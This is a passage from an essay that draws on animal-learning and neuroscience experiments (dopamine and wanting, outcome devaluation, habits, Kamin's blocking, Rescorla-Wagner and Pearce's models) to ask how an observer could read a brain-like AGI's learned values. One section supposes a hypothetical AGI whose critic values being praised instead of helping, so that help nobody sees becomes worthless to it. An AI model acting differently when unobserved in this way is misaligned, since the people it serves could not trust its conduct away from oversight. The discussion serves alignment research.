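Some of the evidence that liking and wanting can separate comes from studies of dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson reviewed the literature and tested what capacity for reward remained in rats after dopamine depletion. The depleted rats still showed liking, and they concluded that dopamine makes rewards wanted but is not responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), also by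 Berridge and Robinson, adds that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need it.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an apparent case of wanting without liking. The experimenters used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to light, and put the rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a painful shock when touched. Whenever a rat came within 2 cm of the rod, a laser activated those neurons. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, and most of them kicked bedding at it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third.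 They flinched each time but came back, and most of them chewed the rod. In a further test they climbed over a block to reach it, and they also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied it. When the experimenters turned the laser off, the attraction soon faded.

When the rats could switch on the laser safely by touching a metal spout, only 4 of 19 did so often. This counts against the explanation that they put up with the shocks simply because they enjoyed the laser. Their flinching suggests that the laser did not dull the pain either. In a different test, where a tone predicted a shock the rats could not avoid, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer. This also counts against pain relief, and it shows that the stimulation did not always make things attractive.

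Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the shock-rod result and found that stimulating only neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor was enough to produce it. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than 2 for controls. The number fell to about 2 when the laser was off and rose to almost 12 when it came back on. This time, more than half of the stimulated rats did work for the laser alone. The eleven that didn't still took about 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for those that did, so enjoyment of the laser is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though eleven rats is a small sample.

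Nguyen and Berridge also argue that the shocks helped make the rod attractive, since stimulated rats were no more drawn than controls to a dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shocks. Their counts make this less convincing. The stimulated rats touched the dummy 18 to 20 times, more often than they touched the live rod, although the experimenters ended live-rod sessions after 20 shocks. The dummy looks unattractive only in comparison with the 26 touches by the control group, which had just four rats.

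Berridge is an author of the salt experiment, the κ model, the dopamine review and both shock-rod papers, so much of this case rests on one laboratory's work. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) fits the case less well. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on the rats' appetite for salt, although shutting down the nucleus accumbens itself had reduced their motivation for it. This result doesn't undermine the distinction between wanting and liking, but it counts against treating dopamine in that region as a general measure of wanting.

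### Where pleasure fits in Byrnes's theory

Byrnes at first set pleasure aside in his series on valence. He later added an account of it, warning of perhaps a 30% chance that he would consider it importantly wrong within a year or two. In this account, pleasure and displeasure, which he calls hedonic tone, are a signal from innate circuits that contributes to valence. Valence is then roughly a weighted average of hedonic tone and the critic's estimate.

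Valence and hedonic tone can differ, as they do for the man who climbs the stairs for a sweater. If the climb has a hedonic tone of −1, the critic's estimate is +4, and the estimate counts for 80% of the total, then valence is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = +3, so he keeps climbing although he isn't enjoying it. During a massage, hedonic tone counts for much more, and it also teaches the critic to value massages. According to Byrnes, even the pleasure of an email from a close friend comes from innate circuits, and thought assessors link the email to those circuits, as they do for the dread of debt.

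On this view, liking and wanting are separate signals, but liking is one input to wanting. That fits the salt-starved rats only roughly. Their faces showed liking before they had tasted any salt in their new state, but they approached the lever as soon as it appeared and showed the liking mostly towards the end of its time in view. The attraction to the shock rod is harder to explain, because neither pleasure nor past experience of the rod seems to account for it. Byrnes places some of the thought assessors in the amygdala, so the laser may have produced a false prediction there, but nobody has shown that it did.

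### Which of these an observer would be reading

By Byrnes's definition, a valence readout measures pursuit. If the thought of approaching a lever gets a high reading, we can expect the rat to approach it as long as its bodily state and the thought stay the same. We can't infer that the rat will enjoy what it gets, and the reading may not even show exactly what the rat is after. Warlow and colleagues noticed that their rats sometimes held a paw back from the rod as if to avoid the shock, and concluded that the rats wanted the rod but did not necessarily want to be hurt. Labelling the valued concept "electric shock" would therefore have misdescribed those rats.

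A reading of hedonic tone would show how well things are currently going for the agent and, on Byrnes's theory, also give some idea of what the agent will learn to pursue. The reading could be negative even while the agent worked hard for something. The critic's estimate shows what the agent expects based on past rewards. It is a good guide to behaviour in conditions like those in training, but it would have failed to predict the rats' behaviour on the first day of salt shortage.

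An observer who had found a promising signal could test whether it tracked prediction, wanting or enjoyment by changing the agent's state and seeing how the signal changed. Zhang and colleagues describe such a test. Rats heard one cue, then a second, then received sugar. The first cue gave the most information about what was coming, the second came just before the sugar and triggered the most approach, and the sugar itself gave the pleasure. Amphetamine strengthened the response of ventral pallidum neurons mainly to the second cue, as did lasting changes left by earlier doses. This did not require the rats to learn a new value for the sugar first, so those neurons appeared to track wanting more than prediction or enjoyment.

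Even a reliable measure of wanting might not reveal an agent's long-term goals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pull of a cue to one of several systems that work in parallel, with others responsible for habits and considered expectations. An addict may feel a powerful urge at the sight of a drug that he no longer expects to enjoy and has decided to give up. In Byrnes's theory, all these influences have to combine in the valence of whatever the addict is thinking at that moment. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the systems are separate, an observer who measured only the response to the drug would detect the urge but miss the decision to quit.

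## Devalued food and values that have gone out of date

The salt-starved rats revalued a lever as soon as they saw it. Animals and people don't always do this, and the outcome-devaluation test is the standard way to find out when they do. An experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for some food, makes the food unpleasant on a separate occasion, and then lets the animal perform the action again without delivering any food. An animal that holds back must be taking account of the food's current value, while one that carries on as before is acting on what it learned before the food became unpleasant. A critic's scores could be out of date in the same way.

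### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind that they didn't have to work for. They then used a drug that causes illness to give one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the lever no longer delivered food, the first group pressed it less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

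Because no food arrives during the test, the rats couldn't have learned to press less from getting disgusting food after each press. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. As with the salt lever, a stored value alone couldn't have produced the change.

Adams reported in 1982 that after 100 rewarded lever presses, rats pressed less once the food had become unpleasant, but after 500 they pressed as much as if the food hadn't changed. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it responds to devaluation and a habit if it doesn't. The usual explanation is that long repetition links the sight of the lever directly to pressing, so the food no longer plays a part.

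Five hundred presses is not a general threshold, however. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, rats that can choose between two responses during training may stay goal-directed even when that training is extensive. Rats also form habits more readily when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just had some. Over the months, some had become less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive.

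### Tasting the food again

The rats in the 1981 experiment ate the food and fell ill several times, so after the first illness they could find out that it now tasted bad. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later tested whether rats need to find this out. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes these studies. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received one injection that made them ill. They pressed less the next time only if they had drunk the sugar solution again in between. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns what something is worth to it by consuming it in its new state.

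Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. After falling ill once after consuming one of the rewards, they performed the matching action less, even though they hadn't tasted that reward again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their boxes, a rat pressed the lever and then pushed a panel to reach its reward, and panel-pushing fell straight after the illness even when lever-pressing didn't. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing the lever was nearly the last step.

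To check this, Balleine and colleagues taught sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar solution. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats became ill immediately after the session and the other eight six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the final action less often than the others but the opening action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately and half of them then drank sugar again. Drinking it again reduced the opening action but did not affect the final one.

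The groups were small, but an earlier experiment had produced the same pattern by feeding rats until they were full, which reduced the value of the food. Balleine and colleagues conclude that expecting imminent food directly affects whatever the animal does just before it, whereas earlier actions depend on the value the animal has learned by tasting. This may also explain why the salt-starved rats didn't need to taste anything first. Their lever signalled that salt was coming, and they had never had to work for the salt. The salt experiment is therefore weak evidence that an animal will update the value of every step in a long plan as quickly as it updates its attraction to a cue.

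The second experiment is also hard to explain with a simple critic. Drinking sugar gave the rats no new experience of the opening action, so a stored value for that action should not have changed. The rats must have inferred from the sugar's new value that the action was no longer worth performing.

### Cached and planned values

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain estimates the value of an action in two ways. It can plan with a model of the world or look up a cached value stored from past experience.

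Suppose a lever leads to food worth 1 on the next step, with γ = 0.9. Both methods value the lever at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An experimenter then spoils the food, and the rat learns, away from the lever, that the food is now worth −1. Looking ahead gives 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 at once, but the cached value is still 0.9. If the lever now delivers the spoiled food, each press moves the cached value a tenth of the way towards the new target of −0.9. The first press brings it to

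0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.9 − 0.9) = 0.72

and after n presses it is −0.9 + 1.8 × 0.9ⁿ. In a real devaluation test no food arrives, so the target is 0 and the cached value only shrinks.

| Presses since the food was spoiled | Cached value, spoiled food delivered | Cached value, no food delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.43 |

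With the food delivered, the cached value turns negative after seven presses. Without it, the value never does.

Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training, planning has the advantage because it makes better use of scarce experience. A single bad taste changes the value of every plan that ends in that food, whereas a cache has to revise each action separately, largely from its other estimates. After long training, the cache has become accurate, but planning still sometimes goes wrong because the brain has to imagine a sequence of steps and can make a mistake at each one. The brain therefore comes to rely on the cache, which accounts for the difference Adams found between 100 and 500 presses. The proposal also implies that actions close to the food should stay flexible for longer, because planning them requires imagining fewer steps.

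Researchers who build models of this kind use the devaluation effect as a basic test. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* simulates the effect first and describes it as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans, but the human evidence is weaker than that description suggests.

### The trouble with producing habits in people

For years the only experimental evidence that extra training makes people less sensitive to devaluation came from a 2009 study of 31 people by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. Participants pressed keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner, then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterward, while those with three days kept pressing as before.

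Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to prevent mild shocks to their wrists. Some saw each signal twice during training and others saw it 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Pressing to protect that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist still at risk, and the extra training made no significant difference. A version with unpleasant noises came closest to showing an effect, but people who had practised on two days were no more habitual than those who had seen each signal four times. In a third task, people earned coins and then learned that some had become worthless. They handled coins they had trained with for three days as flexibly as coins they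 had trained with for one day.

The remaining two experiments closely copied the 2009 procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The three-day groups pressed 8,642 and 11,407 times on average during training, compared with about 2,000 times in each one-day group. They still cut back on the unwanted snack as much as the one-day groups did. In both places the data favoured a model without a training effect by nearly four to one. Longer training might have produced a habit. De Wit's team cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new one.

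Two more teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, tried to repeat the 2009 finding and found no effect of longer training. But most of their participants had hardly adjusted to the devaluation, and both teams suggested that a single day of training was already enough to create a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. A volunteer who is full of crisps knows he won't have to eat the ones he wins now. He may want them for later, or he may press out of boredom. He would seem to be acting from habit even though he was pursuing something he still wanted.

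They therefore replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that stood for money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one, so longer training went with less habit-like behaviour. People who still rated the devalued prize nearly as highly as the other one tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier studies and found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits, but they are still a good reason to check that each participant has stopped wanting the reward.

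Other recent experiments have had more success. Some make people respond very quickly, since a person may fall back on an old response when rushed but choose correctly with a little more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of extra training within about an hour, although the experimenters excluded around half of the participants in the first version of the task. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved training into a phone game that people played in daily life, and found that habits grew with training. Oddly, the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

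By contrast, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key began to reduce the chance of a reward instead of increasing it. People with three days of extra training slowed their pressing as much as people with less. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made responses feel more automatic without making them measurably more habitual. The most plausible reading is that people form habits but usually override them when they have the time and a reason to. An observer who sees only unhurried behaviour could miss an old tendency that would return under pressure.

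It is also doubtful that these habits are cached values. A cached value is a forecast of reward, whereas a habit in the psychologists' sense links a sight to a movement without any forecast, so in an actor-critic system it would belong to the actor. Either would keep a rat pressing the lever. De Wit's team cite studies in which people who relied more on planning in a separate task coped better with devaluation, while their reliance on cached values did not predict how well they coped. In the phone game, an exploratory analysis even linked cached-value learning with goal-directed behaviour. So when an agent keeps doing something pointless, its critic may already be up to date and assign the action a low value, while the actor continues to produce it.

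### Old motives and leftover means

An accurate readout of a critic can still mislead if the critic is out of date. In the lever example, an observer who read the cached value just after the food had been spoiled would get 0.9, which was the value of pressing before the spoiling, and conclude that the rat wanted to press. But if the rat looked ahead, it would avoid the lever. To predict the rat's behaviour, the observer would need both the cached value and the value the rat would get by looking ahead, and some idea of which one was in control.

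The problem is larger for actions that are only means to something else, and the further an action is from the reward, the longer it can keep an outdated value. The temporal-difference rule passes value backwards from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it. Suppose a rat has to turn a key before the lever will work. With food worth 1, the lever's cached value is 0.9 and the key's is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the food drops to −1 and the rat keeps running through the whole sequence, the lever's value turns negative after seven runs. The key's value depends on the lever's, so it doesn't change on the first run and stays positive until the seventeenth.

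People show something similar. A man who has saved for years to buy a house may still be pleased by every deposit after he inherits a house. An observer who saw that he assigned a high value to saving couldn't tell from that value whether he wanted another house, felt safer with money in the bank, or hadn't updated an old estimate.

Byrnes gives a longer chain for a brain-like AGI. The system might value a way of directing its own thinking because it helped with brainstorming, which helped with proving theorems, which helped with debugging code, and so on through ten more links to some innate drive. The separate outputs he proposes for each drive would help trace why the thought appeals to the system, but they are also learned estimates. We might learn from them that the habit of thought once served curiosity, for example, but we couldn't be sure that it still does.

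Byrnes used to argue more broadly that brain algorithms contain no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. He deleted that passage in January 2026, saying he now considered all of it wrong, confused or redundant. The narrower point about learning doesn't depend on that claim, because a critic that stores only one number for each step doesn't record what the step was for.

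### Knowing about a reward without wanting it

A critic can also lack a value that one might expect, given what the agent knows. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels nothing much either way when he imagines taking it. He explains that credit assignment responds strongly to intense feelings experienced firsthand, and only weakly to hearsay or to neuroscience papers about how cocaine binds to dopamine transporters. People therefore become addicted by taking cocaine and not by reading about it. As in the heroin objection, the reward a drug would bring is a poor guide to the value the critic assigns to the thought of taking it.

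The rats that fell ill after drinking sugar were in a roughly similar position. Some part of their brains had linked the sugar with illness, but they kept working for it until they tasted it again.

Information can sometimes change what people pursue without any new experience, though. Participants who read on a screen that gold would now cost them money mostly stopped pressing for it, even though they had never lost money that way. Byrnes's theory can explain this, because the participants already disliked losing money and the sentence on the screen gave them a reason to think of that loss when they thought of gold. A description of cocaine doesn't connect the drug as firmly with anything the reader already wants, though someone who prized intense feelings for their own sake might find it tempting.

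Changes in the body can alter the value of a thought even faster, as they did for the salt-starved rats. Byrnes notes that when he is very nauseous, even the plan of eating cake later becomes somewhat unpleasant. How long a reading will stay accurate therefore depends on what might change. Nausea can alter a thought's valence immediately, and a new fact can do so as soon as the agent takes it into account. If what changes is how an experience feels, the critic's values may not update until the agent has that experience.

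### A devaluation test for an artificial critic

An experimenter could run this test on a game-playing agent. Suppose the agent trains with two levers, one that brings an apple and one that brings a pear, each worth 1 point, until the critic values both levers at 0.9. The experimenter then moves the agent to a room without levers, where it loses a point for touching an apple but is still rewarded for pears. She checks that the critic now gives apples a negative score, for the same reason that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues wanted to check each volunteer. She then switches off learning, returns the agent to the levers and reads the critic's values before the agent acts.

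Switching off learning is a real advantage over animal experiments, because a rat may start learning that the lever no longer pays from the first press. The pear lever is there as a control, since retraining a neural network on one thing can disturb what it has learned about others. The readings might come out in any of these ways:

| Apple lever | Pear lever | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | The critic is using a stored value for the lever |
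| −0.9 | 0.9 | The lever's value now reflects the apple's new worth |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Retraining has disturbed the critic's values generally |

If the apple lever's value has fallen, she could turn off the agent's planning and measure the value again. A return to 0.9 would show that planning had caused the drop. If the value stayed low, that would suggest that the network represents the apple and its lever in overlapping ways, so that learning about the apple also changed the lever's value. In that case, the drop might not carry over to a lever that looked quite different.

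She could also save copies of the agent after 100 and 500 rewarded presses and test both, to separate the effect of training from differences between individuals. She could add a key that the agent must turn before the lever works, to see whether the values of earlier steps lag behind. To reproduce the cocaine example, she could teach the world model, but not the critic, that apples now lose the agent a point. If the critic's score for the apple lever then fell only when the agent looked ahead, observers would know to read the score after the agent had finished planning.

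A version of the test could help to distinguish a useful subgoal from a final goal, a problem that Herd left open. An observer who suspected that an agent valued money only as a way of getting apples could make apples worthless and see whether the value of money fell. If it did, money was at least partly a means to apples. If it didn't, the agent might value money for another reason, or the critic might not yet have updated the value it assigned to money. To find out which, the observer could let the agent keep learning in a world where money still bought apples and nothing else. An out-of-date value would shrink with each purchase of worthless apples, while a value that held steady would suggest some other source of reward.

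## Blocking experiments and the value of a compound thought

The devaluation tests changed the value of one thing, usually a food, to see which other values changed with it. But most thoughts have several parts, and a reward usually arrives when all of them are in mind. The linear critic credits every active concept in proportion to its activity. In the 1960s, psychologists used a noise, a light and an electric shock to test how rats divide such credit.

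### Kamin's blocking experiment

Leon Kamin, of McMaster University, wanted to know whether an animal that already relies on one warning signal would learn about a second one that comes with it. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, describes how he found out. Hungry rats learned to press a bar for food. Then, four times a day, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock, whatever the rat was doing. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured their fear with a suppression ratio:

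ratio = presses during the signal ÷ (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.5 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. The final test presented the light alone to each group of 8 to 20 rats.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | light and noise, 8 trials | none | 0.05 |
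| B | noise, 16 trials | light and noise, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| A | light and noise, 8 trials | noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| 2-B | noise, 24 trials | none | 0.44 |

The rats in group G almost stopped pressing. Those in group B had seen the light come before a shock just as often, but they reacted to it no more than rats that had never seen it. Earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light. Group A had the same trials as group B in a different order and feared the light more, so the number of noise trials can't explain the block. (Kamin put the gap between A and G down to the four days that group A waited for its test.)

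In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin showed that earlier training with the light also blocked learning about the noise. Blocking persisted when the rats received 24 joint trials instead of 8, with the ratio still at 0.45. When they received only four noise trials beforehand, blocking was partial, with a ratio of 0.26.

The rats noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess. Among 153 rats trained with the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when Kamin first added the light. Rats learned to fear the light if the shock became four times stronger when the light was added. Their ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.36 for rats that had received the strong shock from the start. Kamin concluded that a rat learns about a signal only when the event that follows is surprising.

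### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, still counted it as the most influential theory in the field almost thirty years later. For each cue i that is present on a trial,

ΔVᵢ = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the strength of the cue's association with the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that strength. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the outcome, and λ is the total strength that the outcome can support. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. Earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each cue separately, so they predicted that the rats in group B would learn about the light as if the noise weren't there.

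This is the linear critic's learning rule for a simple case where every cue present is fully active, λ is the reward, and nothing of value follows.

To derive blocking, let λ = 1 and αβ = 0.2 for both cues. After 16 trials with the noise alone, its strength is 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.97. When the light joins it, the error is only 0.03, so the light gains 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 on the first trial and less on each later one. If both cues start from zero, the first error is 1 and each gains 0.2. The rule makes these predictions for eight joint trials:

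| Noise trials beforehand | Predicted strength of the light | Kamin's ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The two measures have different scales, but they put the groups in the same order. A stronger shock corresponds to a higher λ. If λ rises to 2 when the light is added, the light's value reaches 0.51 and blocking disappears, much as it did in the experiment.

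The rule is only part of the explanation. It predicts that two new cues will each gain as much on their first trial together as they would alone, but experiments have found that they gain less. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals pay less attention to cues that predict an outcome poorly. Pearce and Bouton cite evidence for both accounts and think blocking probably has more than one cause.

How often a concept has been paired with reward or punishment is an unreliable guide to its value. Some of Kamin's rats had seen the light come before a shock 24 times and still barely feared it. An observer who listed everything that had accompanied an agent's rewards would have only candidates for what the agent values, and some might be worth nothing to it.

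### Built-in limits on credit

Some cues get little credit even when no other cue already predicts the outcome. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some rats then received shocks and others became ill from a toxin or X-rays. The shocked rats later avoided only the light and noise, while the sick rats avoided only the flavour.

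Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that this experiment had no control groups. Shock might make rats wary of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make them wary of tastes, without the rats having learned to associate one with the other. Van Miller and Michael Domjan found that both effects exist but are short-lived. They then ran an experiment that ruled them out. Each rat had one trial, in which licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either a shock or an injection that caused illness. The next day it received the shock or injection it had not yet had, so all the trained rats had experienced both. When tested several days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. Pairing light with illness or taste with shock had no detectable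 effect.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this pattern as it stands. If rats learn more about taste than about light when illness follows, taste must have the higher α. Since α depends only on the cue, rats should also learn more about taste when shock follows, but they learn less. The rule would need a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome.

Byrnes suggests that the thought assessor for nausea may receive signals about taste but none about sights and sounds, in which case it can only associate nausea with tastes. A programmer could impose a similar limit on a machine by giving one of its critic's outputs information about whether someone got help but not about whether anyone was watching. That output couldn't assign value to an audience directly, though it might still assign value to something in its input that tends to accompany one, such as a smile from the person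 helped.

### Helping and being praised

Suppose an AGI receives a reward of 1 whenever it helps someone, and the person always praises it. Its critic adds up a value for "helping" and a value for "being praised". Any two values that sum to 1 will predict the reward perfectly, including these:

| Value of helping | Value of being praised | Helping with praise | Helping unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
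| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

No matter how many times an observer watches the agent help and be praised, they cannot tell from the critic's total score whether it values the help or the praise. Stranger pairs of values, such as 3 for helping and −2 for praise, can give the same total. The difference matters when help goes unseen, because a critic that values only helping makes unseen help as attractive as any other help, while one that values only praise makes it worthless.

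The split that learning reaches depends on the starting values. If both values begin at zero and αβ = 0.2 for each, they rise to (0.2, 0.2) after the first occasion, (0.32, 0.32) after the second and (0.39, 0.39) after the third. They approach (0.5, 0.5), where the error is zero and learning stops. If praise is three times as noticeable as helping, they approach (0.25, 0.75) instead.

Suppose the agent's trainers had already rewarded it for earning praise, so that praise is worth 1 before the agent first helps anyone. The critic then already predicts the reward for helping, so its values stay at (0, 1) and helping is blocked, as the light was. If praise had been worth only 0.6, the two concepts would share the remaining 0.4 equally and end at (0.2, 0.8). In every case the critic predicts the rewards correctly, so further training on the same kind of occasion won't change its values.

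Training can separate the two values only when helping or praise occurs without the other. Suppose the critic's values for helping and praise are (0, 1), and unseen help also earns 1. The error is then 1, and the value of helping rises. The next time helping and praise occur together, their total value is above 1, so both values fall a little. With enough occasions of both kinds, the critic ends at (1, 0).

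Taking away the value of praise later may not have the same effect. After the joint trials, Kamin presented the noise without shocks until his rats no longer feared it, but they still didn't fear the light. If an AGI learns in the same way, making praise worthless would take away its only reason to help, rather than lead it to discover that it had valued helping all along.

### Byrnes's claim that valence is roughly linear

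These examples assume that the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its parts. Byrnes proposes something close to this in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. In his example, the valence of the thought of a teddy bear on a bed combines the values of that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. How much each one counts depends on what the person is attending to.

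He calls the combination additive but also describes it as a weighted average, and the two can give different answers. If a holiday is worth +8 to someone and a free breakfast +2, a sum gives the holiday with breakfast +10. An equal average gives it +5, so adding the breakfast makes the thought less attractive than the holiday alone. In an average, a concept's contribution also depends on how many others are in mind.

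The debt example showed the main difficulty for this claim and how Byrnes avoids it. He treats a framed idea, such as "X is about to end" or "X is false", as a concept with its own value.

A commenter on the post called this post hoc and potentially ad hoc. The commenter argued that Byrnes had given little reason to expect that a suitable family of concepts would always exist, and had not shown how a person comes to have one set of concepts rather than another. Byrnes accepted that readers were entitled to be sceptical, since he had deliberately left the claim unexplained. He added that little else in his series depends on it, and that a weaker version, in which valence is approximately linear in some circumstances, would probably be enough for his purposes.

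The defence can fit any pattern of scores if every combination of concepts can have its own value. Even twenty concepts that are each either on or off have more than a million combinations. To predict anything, the theory has to limit which combinations count as concepts. An experimenter could test the claim by choosing the concepts and estimating their values from one set of thoughts, then using those values to predict the valence of new combinations.

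### Wholes that differ from their parts

Psychologists had faced the same difficulty long before, in a task called negative patterning. An animal gets food after a light or a tone alone, but not after both together. Animals can learn to respond less to the pair than to either one alone. If the values of the light and the tone were added, and each was worth 1, the pair would be worth 2, and the animal should respond most strongly when no food is coming.

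Rescorla and Wagner solved this by assuming that the pair creates an extra cue. If that cue has a value of −2, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Byrnes's framed concepts work the same way, so his defence has a respectable precedent, but it also has the same problem of deciding which combinations get a cue.

John Pearce took a different approach. In his theory, an animal learns a single value for the whole pattern in front of it, and part of that value carries over to other patterns according to their similarity:

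similarity = (number of shared elements)² ÷ (elements in the first pattern × elements in the second)

The light and the pair share one element, so their similarity is 1² ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5. Negative patterning then has a solution without an extra cue, in which the light and the tone each have a value of 2 and the pair has a value of −2. The response to the light is 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, and the response to the pair is −2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

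The theories also disagree about new combinations. If an animal has learned that the light is worth 1 and the tone is worth 1, but has never met them together, adding their values predicts 2 for the pair. Pearce's rule predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, no more than either alone. According to Pearce and Bouton, some experiments of this kind favour Pearce's theory and others favour adding the values. So an observer who knew the value of every concept couldn't assume that a thought combining two attractive ones would be twice as attractive.

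Other experiments give more support to learning about wholes. Pigeons that got food after A and after the pair BC, but not after all three, found it harder to tell BC from ABC than to tell A from ABC. Pearce's theory predicts this because ABC is more like BC than like A, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the reverse.

Another result bears on Herd's idea of changing an agent's motives by raising the value of a chosen concept. Rats learned that A alone brought food and that A with B didn't. The experimenters then paired B alone with food. If the rats had been adding up values, they should then have responded more to A with B than to A alone. They recovered some of their response to the pair but did not reverse their preference. Giving a single concept a high value might therefore change the score of a larger thought by less than the concept's weight suggests.

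A cue can also change the effect of another cue while seeming to have little value itself. Rats usually jerk their heads at a sound that signals food and rear up at a light that does. In one experiment, rats got food after a tone only if a light had come first. They jerked their heads little at the tone alone but much more when it followed the light, so the light seemed to be changing their response to the tone instead of adding one of its own. Psychologists call such a cue an occasion setter, and it can keep this effect even after rats have seen it many times without food. The phrase "about to end" might work similarly, by reversing the effect of whatever it is attached to. If so, an observer who looked for the phrase's own value would find little, and would misread every thought that contained it.

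### Valuing foods nobody has tasted

People often judge combinations they have never experienced. In 2013, Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied this with new foods made from familiar ones, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Their volunteers had never tasted these combinations, so they had to imagine what each would be like to judge its value.

The experimenters scanned the volunteers' brains to infer which memories each person was using to imagine the new food. They relied on the fact that a brain region usually responds less when the same neurons have just been active. People appeared to recall separate memories of both ingredients at once, in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex. These memories also briefly became linked.

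The result supports the idea that the brain builds the value of a new thought from parts it already knows, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to read values one concept at a time. But it doesn't show that the brain adds up the values of the parts. Someone who loves both tea and jelly may find the thought of tea jelly revolting, and she also has to remember both to make that judgment.

### One plan under two descriptions

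The reluctant gym-goer's plan scored +4 when he thought of his resolution and −4 when he thought of the noise and smell, so an observer can't look up the correct score for "going to the gym" without first choosing how to describe it.

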